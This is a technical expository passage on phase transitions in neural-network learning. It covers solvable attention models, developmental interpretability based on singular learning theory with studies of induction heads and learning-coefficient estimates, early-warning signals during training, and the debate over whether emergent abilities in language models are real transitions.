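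The derivation assumes without proof that an iterative algorithm converges, so it is not rigorous. The usual tools for proving convergence fail because the training loss has several minima. Cui and colleagues also derive the equations with the replica method, a standard physics technique that is not rigorous either.

### Two solutions and a threshold

The equations have two solutions that matter:

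- In the positional solution, θ = 0 and m is above 0.
- In the semantic solution, m = 0 and θ is above 0.

If m = 0.45, for instance, the encodings alone give a token a score of about 0.2 with itself and −0.2 with the other token. The softmax turns these scores into weights of 0.6 and 0.4, the same as in A. But the student multiplies the token's content by the same Q, so the weights vary somewhat from sentence to sentence. Cui and colleagues therefore describe the positional solution as only partly positional. In the semantic solution, the encodings have no effect, and the student's projections follow the teacher's.

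Both solutions are minima of the training loss. For a sizeable range of ω, the positional solution has the lower loss when α is below a threshold α_c, and the semantic solution does when α is above it. The error on new sentences drops noticeably once the student uses the semantic solution. The threshold generally rises with ω, because a weaker semantic part takes more data to detect.

At α_c, the overlaps of the lowest-loss solution jump, with θ going from zero to a positive value and m from a positive value to zero, so the transition is first-order. Cui and colleagues call the lower of the two minima the global minimum, meaning the weights with the lowest possible training loss. They found no solution with a lower loss, but they do not rule one out.

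Unlike Tiberi and colleagues' table of path weights, these overlaps identify the mechanism, but only because the researchers knew both candidates in advance.

### Testing the prediction

For the main experiment, Cui and colleagues used d = 1,000, two-token sentences and ω = 0.3. They trained the student by gradient descent for 5,000 passes over the data and averaged each result over 24 instances of the problem. At each value of α, they started one set of students at the positional encoding p₁ and another at the teacher's weights Q⋆. The difference in final training loss between the two sets followed the predicted curve. They repeated the comparison over a grid of ω and α values, and the boundary where the difference changed sign agreed with the predicted threshold.

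They also measured the overlaps and the error on new sentences, and these agreed well with the theory too. For these plots, however, they started the students at p₁ below α_c and at Q⋆ above it. The measurements confirm the predicted size of the overlaps in each solution, but the jump between solutions was produced by changing the starting point. The evidence for the threshold is the comparison of losses, which used both starting points throughout.

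Further experiments relaxed the model's assumptions one at a time. With correlated tokens, or with separate weights for queries and keys, the student needed more data before the semantic solution had the lower loss. Adding a trainable value matrix hardly moved the boundary, and giving the student two lists of weights instead of one made it noisier. The switch from positional to semantic still occurred in all four cases, though Cui and colleagues did not calculate predictions for them.

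### A layer that can only use position

To find out how much the semantic mechanism matters for performance, Cui and colleagues compared the student with a linear layer that multiplies every sentence by the same trainable two-by-two matrix, and so can't respond to content. The layer has only four parameters, and in the limit of large d it has more than enough examples to fit them, so it learns the average of the teacher's attention matrix. Its error is therefore the same at every α.

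Below α_c, the attention head does worse than this linear layer, probably because the head's positional weights change with the random content of the tokens, while the linear layer's stay fixed. Above α_c, the head improves, and beyond a second threshold, α_l, it beats the linear layer. In every setting Cui and colleagues tried, α_l was at least as large as α_c. This suggests the head has to learn the semantic mechanism before it can do better than the best positional approximation.

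The second threshold is the point where two error curves cross. It is not a phase transition, because the head doesn't change abruptly there. Between the two thresholds, the lowest-loss head already attends by content but hasn't yet learned Q⋆ accurately enough to outperform the baseline. Someone who only tracked when attention began to outperform the baseline could therefore place the change of mechanism too late.

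### Where training ends

The theory identifies the weights with the lowest training loss, but training may not reach them. At a first-order transition, the old solution remains a minimum after a better one has appeared, so gradient descent can stop there. The experiments avoided this problem by starting close to the desired solution. Starting at Q⋆ requires already knowing the answer, whereas anyone can start a student at the positional encoding, because it is part of the student's own design.

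Cui and colleagues also ran Adam, a popular variant of gradient descent, from random starting points 140 times at α = 2. With d = 100, runs could end in either solution. With larger d, fewer runs reached the semantic solution than the positional one, and a considerable number reached neither. This is awkward for the theory because its equations become exact as d grows, but training from scratch also became less likely to find the semantic solution.

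Other theories of attention are also limited to global minima. Lavie and colleagues trained several models for each amount of data in their copying task and reported only the runs that reached the global minimum. *Statistical Advantage of Softmax Attention* (2025) predicts the error of a global minimiser for single-location regression.

*Asymptotics of SGD in Sequence-Single Index Models and Single-Layer Attention Networks* (Arnaboldi, Loureiro and colleagues, 2025) studies how training proceeds on nearly the same task. The student sees a fresh example at every step, so the amount of data is not a limit, and ω is the control parameter instead. From a random start, both overlaps are close to zero, about 1/√d, or 0.03 for d = 1,000. The loss has no slope at zero, but it curves downwards. The student needs a number of steps that grows like d log d to move away from this point, and it tends to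 follow the direction in which the loss curves down most steeply. It then moves quickly to full alignment with either the positional encoding or the teacher's semantic weights.

The steepest direction at the start doesn't always lead to the lowest minimum. In one version of the task, the calculation predicts that training switches from the semantic to the positional solution at ω ≈ 0.64. At ω = 0.67, the semantic solution still has the lower loss, but the steepest direction leads to the positional one, and most runs with d = 1,000 end there. Some escape to the semantic solution, which Arnaboldi and colleagues attribute to the student's finite size. In sets of 64 runs, the share that reached the semantic solution changed near the predicted ω, and more sharply as d increased.

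The outcome of training therefore also has a sharp transition, but at a different point from the transition in the global minimum. The curvature of the loss at the starting point determines where training goes, while the depth of the minima determines which solution is best. An order parameter can correctly identify the mechanism in a trained head even when the theory of the global minimum predicts the wrong one.

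Positional encodings can also speed up training but cause it to end at a worse solution. Arnaboldi and colleagues show that, for some tasks, adding them reduces the number of steps needed to leave the starting point from order d³ to order d log² d. For d = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is a drop from a billion steps to roughly 50,000. The encodings do not move the global minimum, but they add local minima where training may end.

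### More layers and more heads

Cui and colleagues' student has one head, one layer and a single list of weights. *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (Troiani, Cui and colleagues, 2025) extends the method to several layers. Each layer works on the previous layer's output, as in a standard transformer, but only the queries and keys are trainable.

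Stacking layers adds few order parameters, even though each layer mixes the tokens further. Every layer only forms weighted combinations of the original tokens, so the final output still depends on the input only through its projections onto each layer's weights. If each layer has one list of weights, a two-layer network needs a two-by-two table of overlaps. The off-diagonal entries turn out to be zero, which leaves one number per layer.

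Troiani and colleagues ask how well anyone who knows how the teacher was built, but not its weights, could recover those weights from the examples. The algorithm they analyse can learn neither layer when α is below about 0.14, something about the second layer only between 0.14 and about 0.79, and something about both layers above 0.79. They define each threshold as the value of α above which even an arbitrarily small hint about the correct weights lets the algorithm reach a substantial overlap with them. The algorithm is provably the best in a class that includes gradient descent, so these thresholds, unlike α_c, limit what training can achieve.

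When Troiani and colleagues trained the same two-layer network by stochastic gradient descent, with far more data than the thresholds require, it also learned the second layer first. They then trained a small transformer with two attention layers to classify real questions by what they ask about. Its layers also learned one after the other, as predicted, but in the opposite order to the prediction.

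*Attention Head Specialization* (Catteau, Duranthon and Zdeborová, 2026) extends the approach to several heads. The task is a version of single-location regression in which the informative token carries several features of different strengths. The order parameters are the overlaps of heads with features and with each other. Catteau and colleagues calculate how these overlaps, which *Specialization of softmax attention heads* followed through training, depend on the amount of data.

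As α increases, the heads learn the features one at a time, from strongest to weakest, with a phase transition at each step. When data is scarce and the penalty on large weights is small, the heads can differ without having learned different features, because each has fitted chance patterns in the training set. Two heads with visibly different attention patterns may therefore not have specialised in anything useful, and only their overlaps with the features show whether they have.

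Catteau and colleagues also trained BERT-Small, a small language model that fills in missing words, from scratch on text datasets of different sizes. They measured how often the strongest attention in the best head falls on the word that another word depends on grammatically. This score rose sharply over a certain range of dataset sizes, and the model's error also changed abruptly. The curves resemble those of the solvable model, but the comparison is qualitative. They cover only one network size, so they cannot show whether the change would sharpen in larger networks.

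### When the weights are no longer low-rank

In all of these models, each head's weights consist of a small number of lists that stays fixed as d grows, so the weight matrix is low-rank. Practical transformers usually have query and key matrices whose width is comparable to d, which lets them compare tokens along many directions. If the theory needed one overlap for each direction, the number of order parameters would grow with the network and the approach would lose its appeal.

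In *Bayes optimal learning of attention-indexed models*, Boncoraglio, Troiani and colleagues (2025) let the width grow in proportion to d. The number of unknown weights and the number of examples needed to learn them then both grow like d². For a single layer, they still need only one overlap, q, which measures how closely the estimated attention weights match the teacher's as a whole. But the equation for q contains an integral over the whole eigenvalue distribution of a noisy version of the weight matrix, whereas the low-rank theories need only a few numbers.

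With two tokens, d = 100 and a width of 50, the theory predicts perfect recovery of the teacher from about 1,875 examples. We can check this by counting. The weight matrix has 5,000 entries, but many different settings give the same attention, which leaves about 3,750 free numbers. Each example contributes two usable numbers rather than three, because adding the same constant to all the scores leaves the softmax unchanged.

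In simulations, gradient descent also seemed to reach perfect recovery at the predicted threshold. Below the threshold, a single run had a higher error than the theoretical optimum, but averaging the results from many starting points brought the error close to that optimum. Boncoraglio and colleagues say this success is not yet understood. It shows that training from scratch can reach the best solution in some attention models, so the failures in the positional-semantic task may be largely due to its competing minima.

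Some transitions occur only when the rank is low. Boncoraglio and colleagues also study a teacher that puts all its attention on the highest-scoring token. When the width is small compared with d, a student learns nothing about this teacher until the number of examples passes about 0.56 times d times the width. When the width is proportional to d, this threshold disappears, and the estimate starts to improve once the number of examples is comparable to d². A sharp onset in a low-rank model therefore may not appear in a head of realistic width.

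*Single-Head Attention in High Dimensions* (2025) studies wide heads trained by minimising a loss, which is closer to practice than analysing an ideal estimate. It predicts the error at the global minimum by solving an optimisation problem with six variables, though the predictions also depend on the eigenvalue distribution of the teacher's weights.

The number of order parameters therefore stays small for one wide layer. With several layers, the overlaps form a table with one entry for each pair of layers. This table is still small, but computing its entries exactly requires recovering several large matrices from observations with correlated noise. Boncoraglio and colleagues call this a challenging open problem, for which only approximations are available.

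The order parameters also become harder to interpret. In the positional-semantic model, m and θ each refer to one known direction, so a change in either has an obvious meaning. The overlap q in the wide model combines very many directions. It measures how much of the teacher's attention the student has recovered, but we cannot tell from its value alone whether the student attends by position, by content or by both.

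## The case for reading a model through the transitions in its training

The theories described so far predict transitions in attention networks that are simple enough to solve. Developmental interpretability starts instead from ordinary training runs. Researchers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, at successive steps of training and look for periods when its internal structure changes. Jesse Hoogland, Daniel Murfet and their colleagues at Timaeus, an AI safety research organisation, have led this approach. Their working hypothesis is that enough of a network's structure forms in transitions for researchers to organise their explanation of the network around them. They don't claim that all of its structure forms this way.

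Hoogland (2025), in *Singular Learning Theory and AI Safety*, compares training with the growth of a zebrafish embryo, whose cells split into more and more specialised types. He argues that transitions are easier to study than end states because there are far fewer of them. This is true if we count only the transitions along a single line of cells. Ten rounds of two-way splits can produce 1,024 types of cell, but each cell has been through only ten splits. A training run also follows a single path, though the analogy can't show that this path consists of a few clear splits.

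Safety is another reason to detect transitions. An observer can extrapolate from a model's recent behaviour while the model changes slowly, but extrapolation fails at a sudden transition. This reason would hold even if much of the model's structure formed gradually.

### Accuracy against simplicity

The approach is based on singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe has developed for over two decades. The theory describes Bayesian learning, which assigns a probability to every setting of the weights, as in Tiberi and colleagues' calculation. A region of weight space can have a high total probability because its weights fit the data very well, or because it contains a great many weights that fit fairly well.

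In a region around a minimum of the loss, let V(ε) be the volume of weights whose loss is within ε of that minimum. As ε shrinks, V(ε) shrinks roughly like ε^λ, where the exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If the network has a single weight w and the loss is w², the loss is below ε when w lies between −√ε and √ε, so the volume is 2√ε and λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, λ is 1/4, and if w has no effect on the loss, λ is 0.

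A network whose d weights are all determined by the data has λ = d/2, and each direction in which the weights can change without affecting the network's behaviour lowers λ. Hoogland gives the example of a dead neuron, whose output is always zero. Multiplying this output by any number doesn't change the network's behaviour, so the weights have a free direction. A landscape with many free directions is degenerate, and a low λ means a simple solution.

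With n samples, a setting of the weights keeps a substantial share of the probability only if its average loss is within about 1/n of the minimum. The volume of such settings is about n^−λ, and the probability of each is proportional to exp(−nL), where L is the loss at the minimum. Multiplying the two and taking the negative logarithm gives the free energy of the region:

F ≈ nL + λ log n

The region with the lowest free energy is the most probable. The first term penalises inaccuracy and the second complexity, much as energy competes with the number of configurations in the magnet.

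Suppose region B has a loss 0.01 lower than region A's, but a λ 5 higher. B becomes more probable once 0.01n exceeds 5 log n, at n ≈ 4,170. With 1,000 samples, B's better fit counts 10 in its favour and its extra complexity counts 34.5 against it, so A is far more probable. With 10,000 samples, the figures are 100 and 46, so B is far more probable. Near the threshold, the odds go from ten to one against B to ten to one in its favour within about 520 samples. Hoogland calls this a first-order transition because the probability jumps from one region to the other.

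The formula leaves out smaller terms, which can shift the threshold. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) assume that these terms cancel and apply the calculation to alignment. They argue that with limited data, Bayesian learning can prefer a simple solution that misses part of what the developers intended, even if the intended solution is the most accurate on the data.

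### Why gradient descent may behave differently

The free-energy formula compares whole regions at a given number of samples, while stochastic gradient descent moves one set of weights along one path. Training can end in a region that isn't the most probable one because the outcome also depends on the starting point and the barriers between regions, which the formula omits. In the positional-semantic task, the starting point often determined which solution training reached. The number of samples n also has no exact counterpart in a training run, where the control parameter is the training step. Hoogland describes Bayesian learning as an idealised model of gradient descent and concedes that there is a gap between the two.

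In some small networks, gradient descent and Bayesian learning do behave alike. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues cite an experiment by Carroll and colleagues on transformers that infer a linear relationship from examples in the context. Training first approached a general solution with a low estimated λ, then moved to one with a higher λ that had memorised the training tasks. The free-energy formula predicts the same order as n increases. *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers* (Hoogland, Wang and colleagues, 2024) cites a similar result for small autoencoders, networks that compress and reconstruct their input, in which both Bayesian learning and gradient descent switched rapidly between ways of encoding the input. These examples make the Bayesian theory a reasonable source of hypotheses, but each hypothesis still has to be tested on real training runs.

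### The induction-head transition

The transition that most motivated the approach involves induction heads. Given the text A B C A B, an induction head finds the earlier B and predicts C, the token that followed it. In the usual circuit, a copy head in an earlier layer records the preceding token at each position. The induction head then attends to the position whose recorded token is B. That position holds C, so the head raises the probability of C.

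Olsson and colleagues tracked how these heads formed in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022). Early in training, their models relied on token frequencies and gained nothing from the earlier occurrence of A B. According to *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), the heads then formed in a narrow window, between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training text. In the same window, the training loss showed a small bump and the models improved sharply at in-context learning, the ability to use information from earlier in the text.

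Removing an induction head from a trained model shows only that the model depends on it after training. Olsson and colleagues therefore also changed the architecture in a way that affected when induction heads could form, and the improvement in in-context learning shifted accordingly.

Induction heads appear in different places in different models. Olsson and colleagues found them in the last layer of small attention-only models, but mostly in the first half of models with 24 and 40 layers. Researchers find them by giving the model a random sequence twice and measuring how strongly each head attends from a token in the second copy to the token that followed it in the first. This prefix-matching score serves as an order parameter for a single head, with the training step as the control parameter.

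If the transition is a regular effect of training, it should be possible to predict when it will happen. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, trained models on a billion tokens of web text while varying the batch size B (the number of sequences per update) and the context size C (the length of each sequence). They dated the transition from the first bend in the prefix-matching curve, and found that the number of updates before it is about

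U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 C^0.62)

For sequences of 1,024 tokens, this gives about 2,800 updates (46 million tokens) with a batch of 16, and about 780 updates (410 million tokens) with a batch of 512. The transition therefore takes fewer updates but more tokens when the batch is larger. The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986. Model size made no significant difference between 50 million and 7 billion parameters.

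When Aoyama and colleagues increased the share of passages with repeated two-token sequences in the training text, the score rose more steeply but didn't start rising significantly earlier or later. Models with contexts of 16 tokens or fewer never formed induction heads.

The formula lets developers predict, before training starts, when the transition will occur, which few other results in interpretability can do. However, Aoyama and colleagues fitted it to data rather than deriving it from singular learning theory. The formula also implies that researchers have to look for the transition very early in training. The first checkpoint of OLMo, an openly released family of models, comes after 4 billion tokens, and Aoyama and colleagues think that is probably too late to see it.

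### Stages in the local learning coefficient

We can look for induction heads because we know what they do. Hoogland and colleagues wanted to detect transitions without knowing in advance what would form, so they tracked the local learning coefficient of a language model with two attention layers and about 3 million parameters.

They could not measure the volume V(ε) directly in so many dimensions, so they estimated λ with a sampler called stochastic-gradient Langevin dynamics (SGLD). It starts at the trained weights and takes many small steps, each combining the gradient with random noise, while an added pull keeps the weights near their starting point. The estimate of λ is the loss's average rise above its starting value, multiplied by a constant that depends on the sampler's settings. If the constant is 1,000 and the average rise is 0.02, the estimate is 20. In a degenerate landscape,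 many nearby weights also have a low loss, so the rise and the estimate are small.

Hoogland and colleagues divided training at the plateaus of the λ curve, where the estimate briefly stops changing. They then examined what the model had learned between plateaus:

| Stage | Training steps | Main changes |
|---|---|---|
| LM1 | 0–900 | The model learns which token tends to follow the current one |
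| LM2 | 900–6,500 | It starts to use token positions and learns common three- and four-token sequences |
| LM3 | 6,500–8,500 | Copy heads form |
| LM4 | 8,500–17,000 | Induction heads form and in-context learning improves |
| LM5 | After 17,000 | No significant change found |

LM4 lasted as long as the three earlier stages combined, so a transition here is a bounded period of change rather than a jump. The induction circuit also began to form before its own stages. During LM2, the heads that later formed the circuit started to read from and write to the same part of the residual stream, although this was not yet visible in their attention patterns or outputs.

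They repeated the analysis on a transformer with about 50,000 parameters that learned linear regression from examples in its context. This model also went through five stages. In the first, it learned to make the best prediction it could without using the context, and in the second it learned to use the context. In the third and fourth, it got better on typical inputs but worse on unusually large ones, while many weights in its final normalisation layer went to zero.

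Repeating training from different random starting points produced similar stages. In the regression model, simpler measures of the loss landscape's curvature did not show clear boundaries between stages. This is good evidence that the coefficient can locate changes nobody specified in advance, though someone still has to work out what changed.

The link with the theory is weaker. In the typical exchange, a region with lower loss and higher λ replaces another, but λ fell during LM3 and during the third and fourth stages of the regression model. A fall in λ at constant loss would also lower the free energy, but Hoogland and colleagues call a full account of these stages an open problem. They also haven't established a causal connection between changes in λ and changes in the model. λ is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, and a model in the middle of training usually isn't at one.

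### Finding circuits with susceptibilities

A single coefficient for a whole model can show when the model changed, but not which attention heads changed or what they do. To study individual heads, Baker, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Structural Inference*, borrow another quantity from physics, called susceptibility. A magnet's susceptibility measures how much its magnetisation responds to a small change in the external field. For a network, they calculate how one attention head responds to a small change in the data, such as a slightly larger share of computer code.

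They prove that this response can be calculated without retraining the model:

χ = −Cov(φ, ΔL)

The sampler changes the weights of one head and holds the rest fixed. For each change, φ is the rise in the overall loss, and ΔL is the loss on the changed data minus the loss on the original data. The covariance of φ and ΔL measures whether they rise and fall together.

The same calculation works for a single token in its context. After Baker and colleagues subtract each head's average, a negative χ means that moves that raise the overall loss also make the token less likely, so the head probably helps to predict it. A positive χ means that those moves make the token more likely, so the head probably suppresses it.

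Baker and colleagues calculated these values for all 16 heads of a two-layer language model with 3 million parameters, using 20,000 tokens from each of several datasets. The strongest pattern in the resulting table was nearly the same for every head and seemed to reflect word boundaries. It accounted for 95 per cent of the variance in the first layer and 99 per cent in the second.

The second pattern accounted for only 1.8 and 0.4 per cent of the variance, but it separated the five heads of the induction circuit from the other eleven in all four models the researchers trained from different random starting points. Earlier experiments had identified this circuit by removing heads, and the susceptibilities recovered it without using those results. But the researchers could recognise the pattern only because they already knew the circuit. Someone studying an unfamiliar model might well ignore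 such a small pattern.

*Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) tracks susceptibilities through training and plots them as a map that changes shape as the model learns. The map shows the induction circuit forming, along with a previously unknown structure for counting spaces and similar tokens. It develops in much the same way across training runs. *Towards Spectroscopy* (2026) reports responses to hundreds of patterns, from basic syntax to the conventions of specialised texts, in a 14-million-parameter model from Pythia, an open family with many saved checkpoints. *Patterning in Practice* (2026) estimates susceptibilities in a 9-billion-parameter reward model, a model trained to score outputs, so the method is at least feasible at that size.

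### A test in a billion-parameter model

Such measurements are harder to check in a large model, because researchers rarely know its circuits from independent evidence. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, built such a check for Pythia-1B. The task was to close nested brackets correctly. For example, the next closing bracket after "( [" has to be "]".

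Ji and colleagues first identified the circuit using interventions alone. It contains 26 of the model's 144 components (attention heads and feed-forward blocks). Some of these 26 components track which brackets are open. When the researchers removed that information from those components' outputs, accuracy on new strings fell from 61.4 to 14.8 per cent. Removing random information of the same size left accuracy between 58.4 and 62.6 per cent.

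They then measured the geometry around every component at all 154 checkpoints and compared it with the component's causal effect, which is how much the model's predictions change when its output is set to zero. They used three measures:

- The Fisher trace adds up how strongly the predictions respond to small weight changes in every direction.
- The direction count estimates how many directions the data constrain, and is the closest of the three to the learning coefficient.
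- The gain sensitivity measures how strongly the predictions respond when the component's output is made slightly larger or smaller.

The table gives the median correlations between changes in each measure from one checkpoint to the next and changes in causal effect.

| Measure | Correlation with the component's own effect | Correlation with the median effect of all components |
|---|---|---|
| Fisher trace | 0.51 | 0.50 |
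| Direction count | 0.40 | 0.13 |
| Gain sensitivity | 0.97 | 0.12 |

A component's Fisher trace follows the typical component almost as well as it follows that component, so it mostly reflects a trend across the whole model. Gain sensitivity does much better, but it is close to a small-scale version of the intervention it predicts. The direction count is specific to each component, but its correlation with causal effect drops to 0.09 for the 26 circuit components. Ji and colleagues explain that a circuit component grows stronger along directions the data already constrain, which leaves the count unchanged. The direction count is the measure closest to the theory, but it therefore misses much of the growth of the one circuit they had identified.

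Another problem is that components can back each other up, so removing all eight heads of the first layer does far more damage than the individual removals would suggest. The sum of the heads' Fisher traces had a correlation of 0.71 with the sum of the individual effects, but only 0.03 with the effect of removing all eight together.

At the final checkpoint, ranking the components by estimated learning coefficient gave roughly the same order as ranking them by causal effect, with a correlation of 0.64. On brackets in natural text, where Ji and colleagues had not identified the circuit, the correlation was only 0.16. Pythia-1B learns this task only partially and gradually, so the study can show whether the geometry of the loss landscape tracks mechanism in a large model, but it does not test whether either changes abruptly.

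### Early warnings from correlated losses

All of these methods describe a transition as it happens or afterward. In *From Density Matrices to Phase Transitions in Deep Learning*, Hennick and Corlouer propose a signal that would appear beforehand. The post *early warning signals for capabilities during training*, which explains the preprint, starts from the idea that a new ability affects many examples at once. As training begins to move toward the ability, the losses on those examples should start to rise and fall together, which could happen before the average loss improves.

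Hennick and Corlouer calculate a warning signal, which they call the spectral heat capacity, from the losses on a fixed set of examples over a sliding window of training steps. They compute the covariance between the losses for every pair of examples. The eigenvalues of the resulting matrix give the strengths of independent patterns of fluctuation in the losses, and the spectral heat capacity is the variance of these eigenvalues.

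If the losses on four examples fluctuate independently with variance 1, the eigenvalues are all 1 and the signal is 0. If the four losses rise and fall together by the same amount, the eigenvalues are 4, 0, 0 and 0, and the signal is 3. The eigenvector for the largest eigenvalue shows which examples are moving together, which gives a clue to the ability that is forming. The calculation doesn't sample the weights, so it takes much less compute than estimating λ.

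According to the post, growing fluctuations can warn of a second-order transition but generally not of a first-order one, a point Lavie and colleagues also make. The post makes an exception for transitions that start from a small nucleus of the new state, which an observer may be able to detect. But in singular learning theory, the exchange between regions is first-order. If training works that way, the most important transitions may give little warning.

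*Early-Warning Signals of Grokking via Loss-Landscape Geometry* (2026) tests another spectral signal, which compares the strengths of successive patterns in the weight updates. It does so on grokking, in which a network begins to generalise long after it has fitted its training examples. The signal stayed between about 2 and 6, without the predicted spikes. This is only weak evidence against the prediction, which concerned much larger networks.

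### Faint transitions and unreliable estimates

One objection to developmental interpretability is that a large model may have too many transitions for them to be useful. A detector that responded to all of them would go off constantly, and one that responded only to the largest could miss the change that matters for safety. Hoogland and colleagues expect only "macroscopic" changes, such as the onset of in-context learning, to show up as separate stages in the local learning coefficient of a whole model.

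Defenders reply that transitions probably vary in size, and that better instruments will reveal smaller ones. Measuring λ for separate parts of a model, or susceptibilities for separate tokens, is a step in that direction. They acknowledge that there could be a gap between a few obvious transitions and changes too small to study practically, with nothing detectable in between. The hundreds of patterns in *Towards Spectroscopy* show that the instruments can detect fine detail, but the patterns come from a finished model, and finding them did not require any transitions. Some sympathetic researchers doubt that transitions should be central, since singular learning theory might explain how networks generalise whether or not their training has transitions.

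A more technical worry is that the estimates of λ may be unreliable. *A Basin-Selection Perspective on Grokking via Singular Learning Theory* (2026) varies only the sampler's settings on a fixed trained model, and finds that the estimate changes systematically with the strength of the pull that keeps the weights near their starting point. The paper concludes that estimates are comparable only if these settings stay constant, and that comparing them with theoretical values is difficult. Researchers can still use the estimates to date stages within a single training run, because dating depends on changes in λ and not on its absolute value.

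*From Global to Local* (2025) finds that the standard SGLD sampler may also produce plausible but inaccurate results for attention heads. A version that adapts its step size to each weight gives more consistent curves, and it fails with an obvious numerical error when its steps are too large. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) uses a sampler of this kind, and Ji and colleagues report that this line of work has reached models with 6.9 billion parameters.

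Ji and colleagues raise a problem with large models that a better step size may not solve. Under standard settings in Pythia-1B, the sampler moved each weight by several times its typical size and changed the model's predictions, so the resulting estimate doesn't describe the immediate surroundings of the trained model. When the pull toward the trained weights was strong enough to prevent this, the estimate reflected little except the pull.

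To solve this, they used only draws that preserve the predictions. Within that limit, ordinary curvature explained almost everything, and at one setting the next correction was only 0.03 per cent of the direction count. The count also grew by a factor of about 15 when they made the measurement a hundred times more sensitive, so it never settled on a value that could serve as λ. However, the standard sampler's estimates tracked something the local measures missed, which was the point at which the model learned how far back the last unmatched bracket was. The correlation was 0.46. The estimates may be a useful signal of development in large models, but it is no longer clear that they measure the λ in the free-energy formula.

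## Whether sharp changes in a language model's behaviour are phase transitions

A sudden rise in a model's test score may come from the scoring rule rather than the model. Suppose a correct answer has ten tokens, and the test gives credit only if all ten are right. A model that gets each token right with probability 0.8, independently of the others, will get about 11% of answers right (0.8^10). At 0.9 per token it gets 35%, and at 0.99 it gets 90%. An increase of less than a quarter in accuracy per token has therefore raised the score about eightfold.

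Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo used this argument in 2023 to challenge the idea of emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) had defined these as abilities that larger models have and smaller models lack, so nobody could predict them by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the objection that scores such as exact match jump as models grow, while the underlying loss and token probabilities improve smoothly.

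A jump of this kind is a crossover by the physicist's definition. For the score to rise from 10 to 90 per cent, the error rate per token has to fall by a factor of about 20, whether the answer has ten tokens or a hundred. Researchers usually plot scores against model size on a logarithmic scale. On such a plot, if the error rate falls as a power of model size, longer answers shift the rise towards larger models but don't make it sharper.

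### Replies to the objection

The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025) denies that emergent abilities disappear when the metric changes, citing discontinuities in tasks such as modular arithmetic and translation between French and English.

*Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) argues that a smooth metric may not measure what a model has learned. One such metric is the Brier score, which adds up the squared differences between the probabilities a model gives to the options and the right answer, coded as 1 for the correct option and 0 for the others. Lower scores are better. On four-option questions where each option is correct equally often, a model that always puts all its probability on the first option averages 1.5, while a model that always gives each option 25 per cent scores 0.75. The second model scores much better,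 although neither has learned anything about the questions.

*Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes the paper as concluding that abilities emerge when the training loss reaches a tipping point, and that this tipping point remains when performance is measured with continuous metrics. This makes training loss, rather than model size, the control parameter. But a tipping point on a plotted curve could still be a fast, smooth change.

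A jump can also come from comparing too few models. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) find that models of the same size can split into those that acquire an ability and those that don't, depending on the random starting point of training. The share that acquire it changes continuously with size. If that share rises from 20 to 40 to 60 per cent over three sizes, a researcher who trains one model at each size may well see a failure followed by a success and conclude that the ability appeared suddenly. Zhao and colleagues find the same pattern with continuous loss metrics, so the scoring rule can't be the whole explanation.

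Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for such jumps within single training runs. They used ten runs for each of five Pythia models, from 14 million to 410 million parameters. In one task, the model had to repeat a sequence from earlier in the text. The probability of the correct next token stayed very small, then jumped between one checkpoint and the next. The timing of the jump varied between runs, but on average it came earlier in larger models.

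The models' attention patterns changed in the same interval. Baherwani and colleagues took the patterns of 16 heads from just after the jump and imposed them on the checkpoint just before it, which produced most of the improvement.

This is good evidence that some jumps are more than scoring artefacts, but it doesn't show how sharp they are. Most of the checkpoints are 1,000 steps apart, so a change that took several hundred steps would look instantaneous. Probability is also a curved function of the logits. If the correct token's logit rises steadily from 5 below that of its only likely alternative to 5 above it, the token's probability goes from 0.7 to 99.3 per cent, with most of the rise in the middle. The curve has the same shape as the one for a single spin in a magnetic field.

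### Comparing whole output distributions

All of these studies had to decide what counts as a correct answer. *Phase Transitions in the Output Distribution of Large Language Models* avoids that decision by comparing everything the model might write at neighbouring values of a control parameter. The method of Arnold and colleagues comes from physics, where researchers use it to find transitions without first choosing an order parameter. It has five steps:

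1. Choose evenly spaced values of the control parameter, and generate thousands of short texts at each one.
2. Calculate how probable each text is at the neighbouring values too, by multiplying the probabilities of its tokens.
3. Pick a point halfway between two values. Average the probabilities over the L values to its left, and separately over the L values to its right.
4. Calculate how well an ideal observer could tell, from one text, which side it came from. The resulting dissimilarity is 0 if the two sides are indistinguishable and 1 if the observer can always tell them apart.
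5. Repeat this at every point and look for peaks.

In step 4, a text x from the left side contributes 2P_left(x)/(P_left(x) + P_right(x)) − 1, and a text from the right side contributes the same expression with the sides exchanged. Suppose the model can write only "True" or "False". The dissimilarity is 0.64 if it writes "True" with probability 0.9 on the left and 0.1 on the right, and about 0.02 if those probabilities are 0.9 and 0.8.

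Arnold and colleagues first varied an integer T in the prompt, asking models whether T is larger than 42 and generating 10,280 texts of ten tokens for each value. The dissimilarity had a clear peak at 42 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, which is fine-tuned to follow instructions. It also peaked for NVIDIA's chat-tuned version of Llama 3, but not for the base models, which had no such fine-tuning.

When the prompt was just a number, all the Pythia models had a peak between 2020 and 2021. This is probably because their tokenizer, the program that splits text into tokens, represents numbers just below 2021 as one token and numbers from 2021 up as two. The method can therefore find changes nobody was looking for, but it doesn't explain them. The peak at 42 isn't a phase transition in the physicist's sense either, because a one-line program that compares two numbers would produce the same peak without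 having a large number of interacting parts.

Varying the sampling temperature for Pythia-70M produced the two peaks described earlier, near T = 0.02 and T = 0.5. These peaks divide the temperature range into frozen, coherent and random regimes. However, the result depends strongly on the prompt. Many other prompts gave a peak near T = 1, a peak at a much lower temperature, or both.

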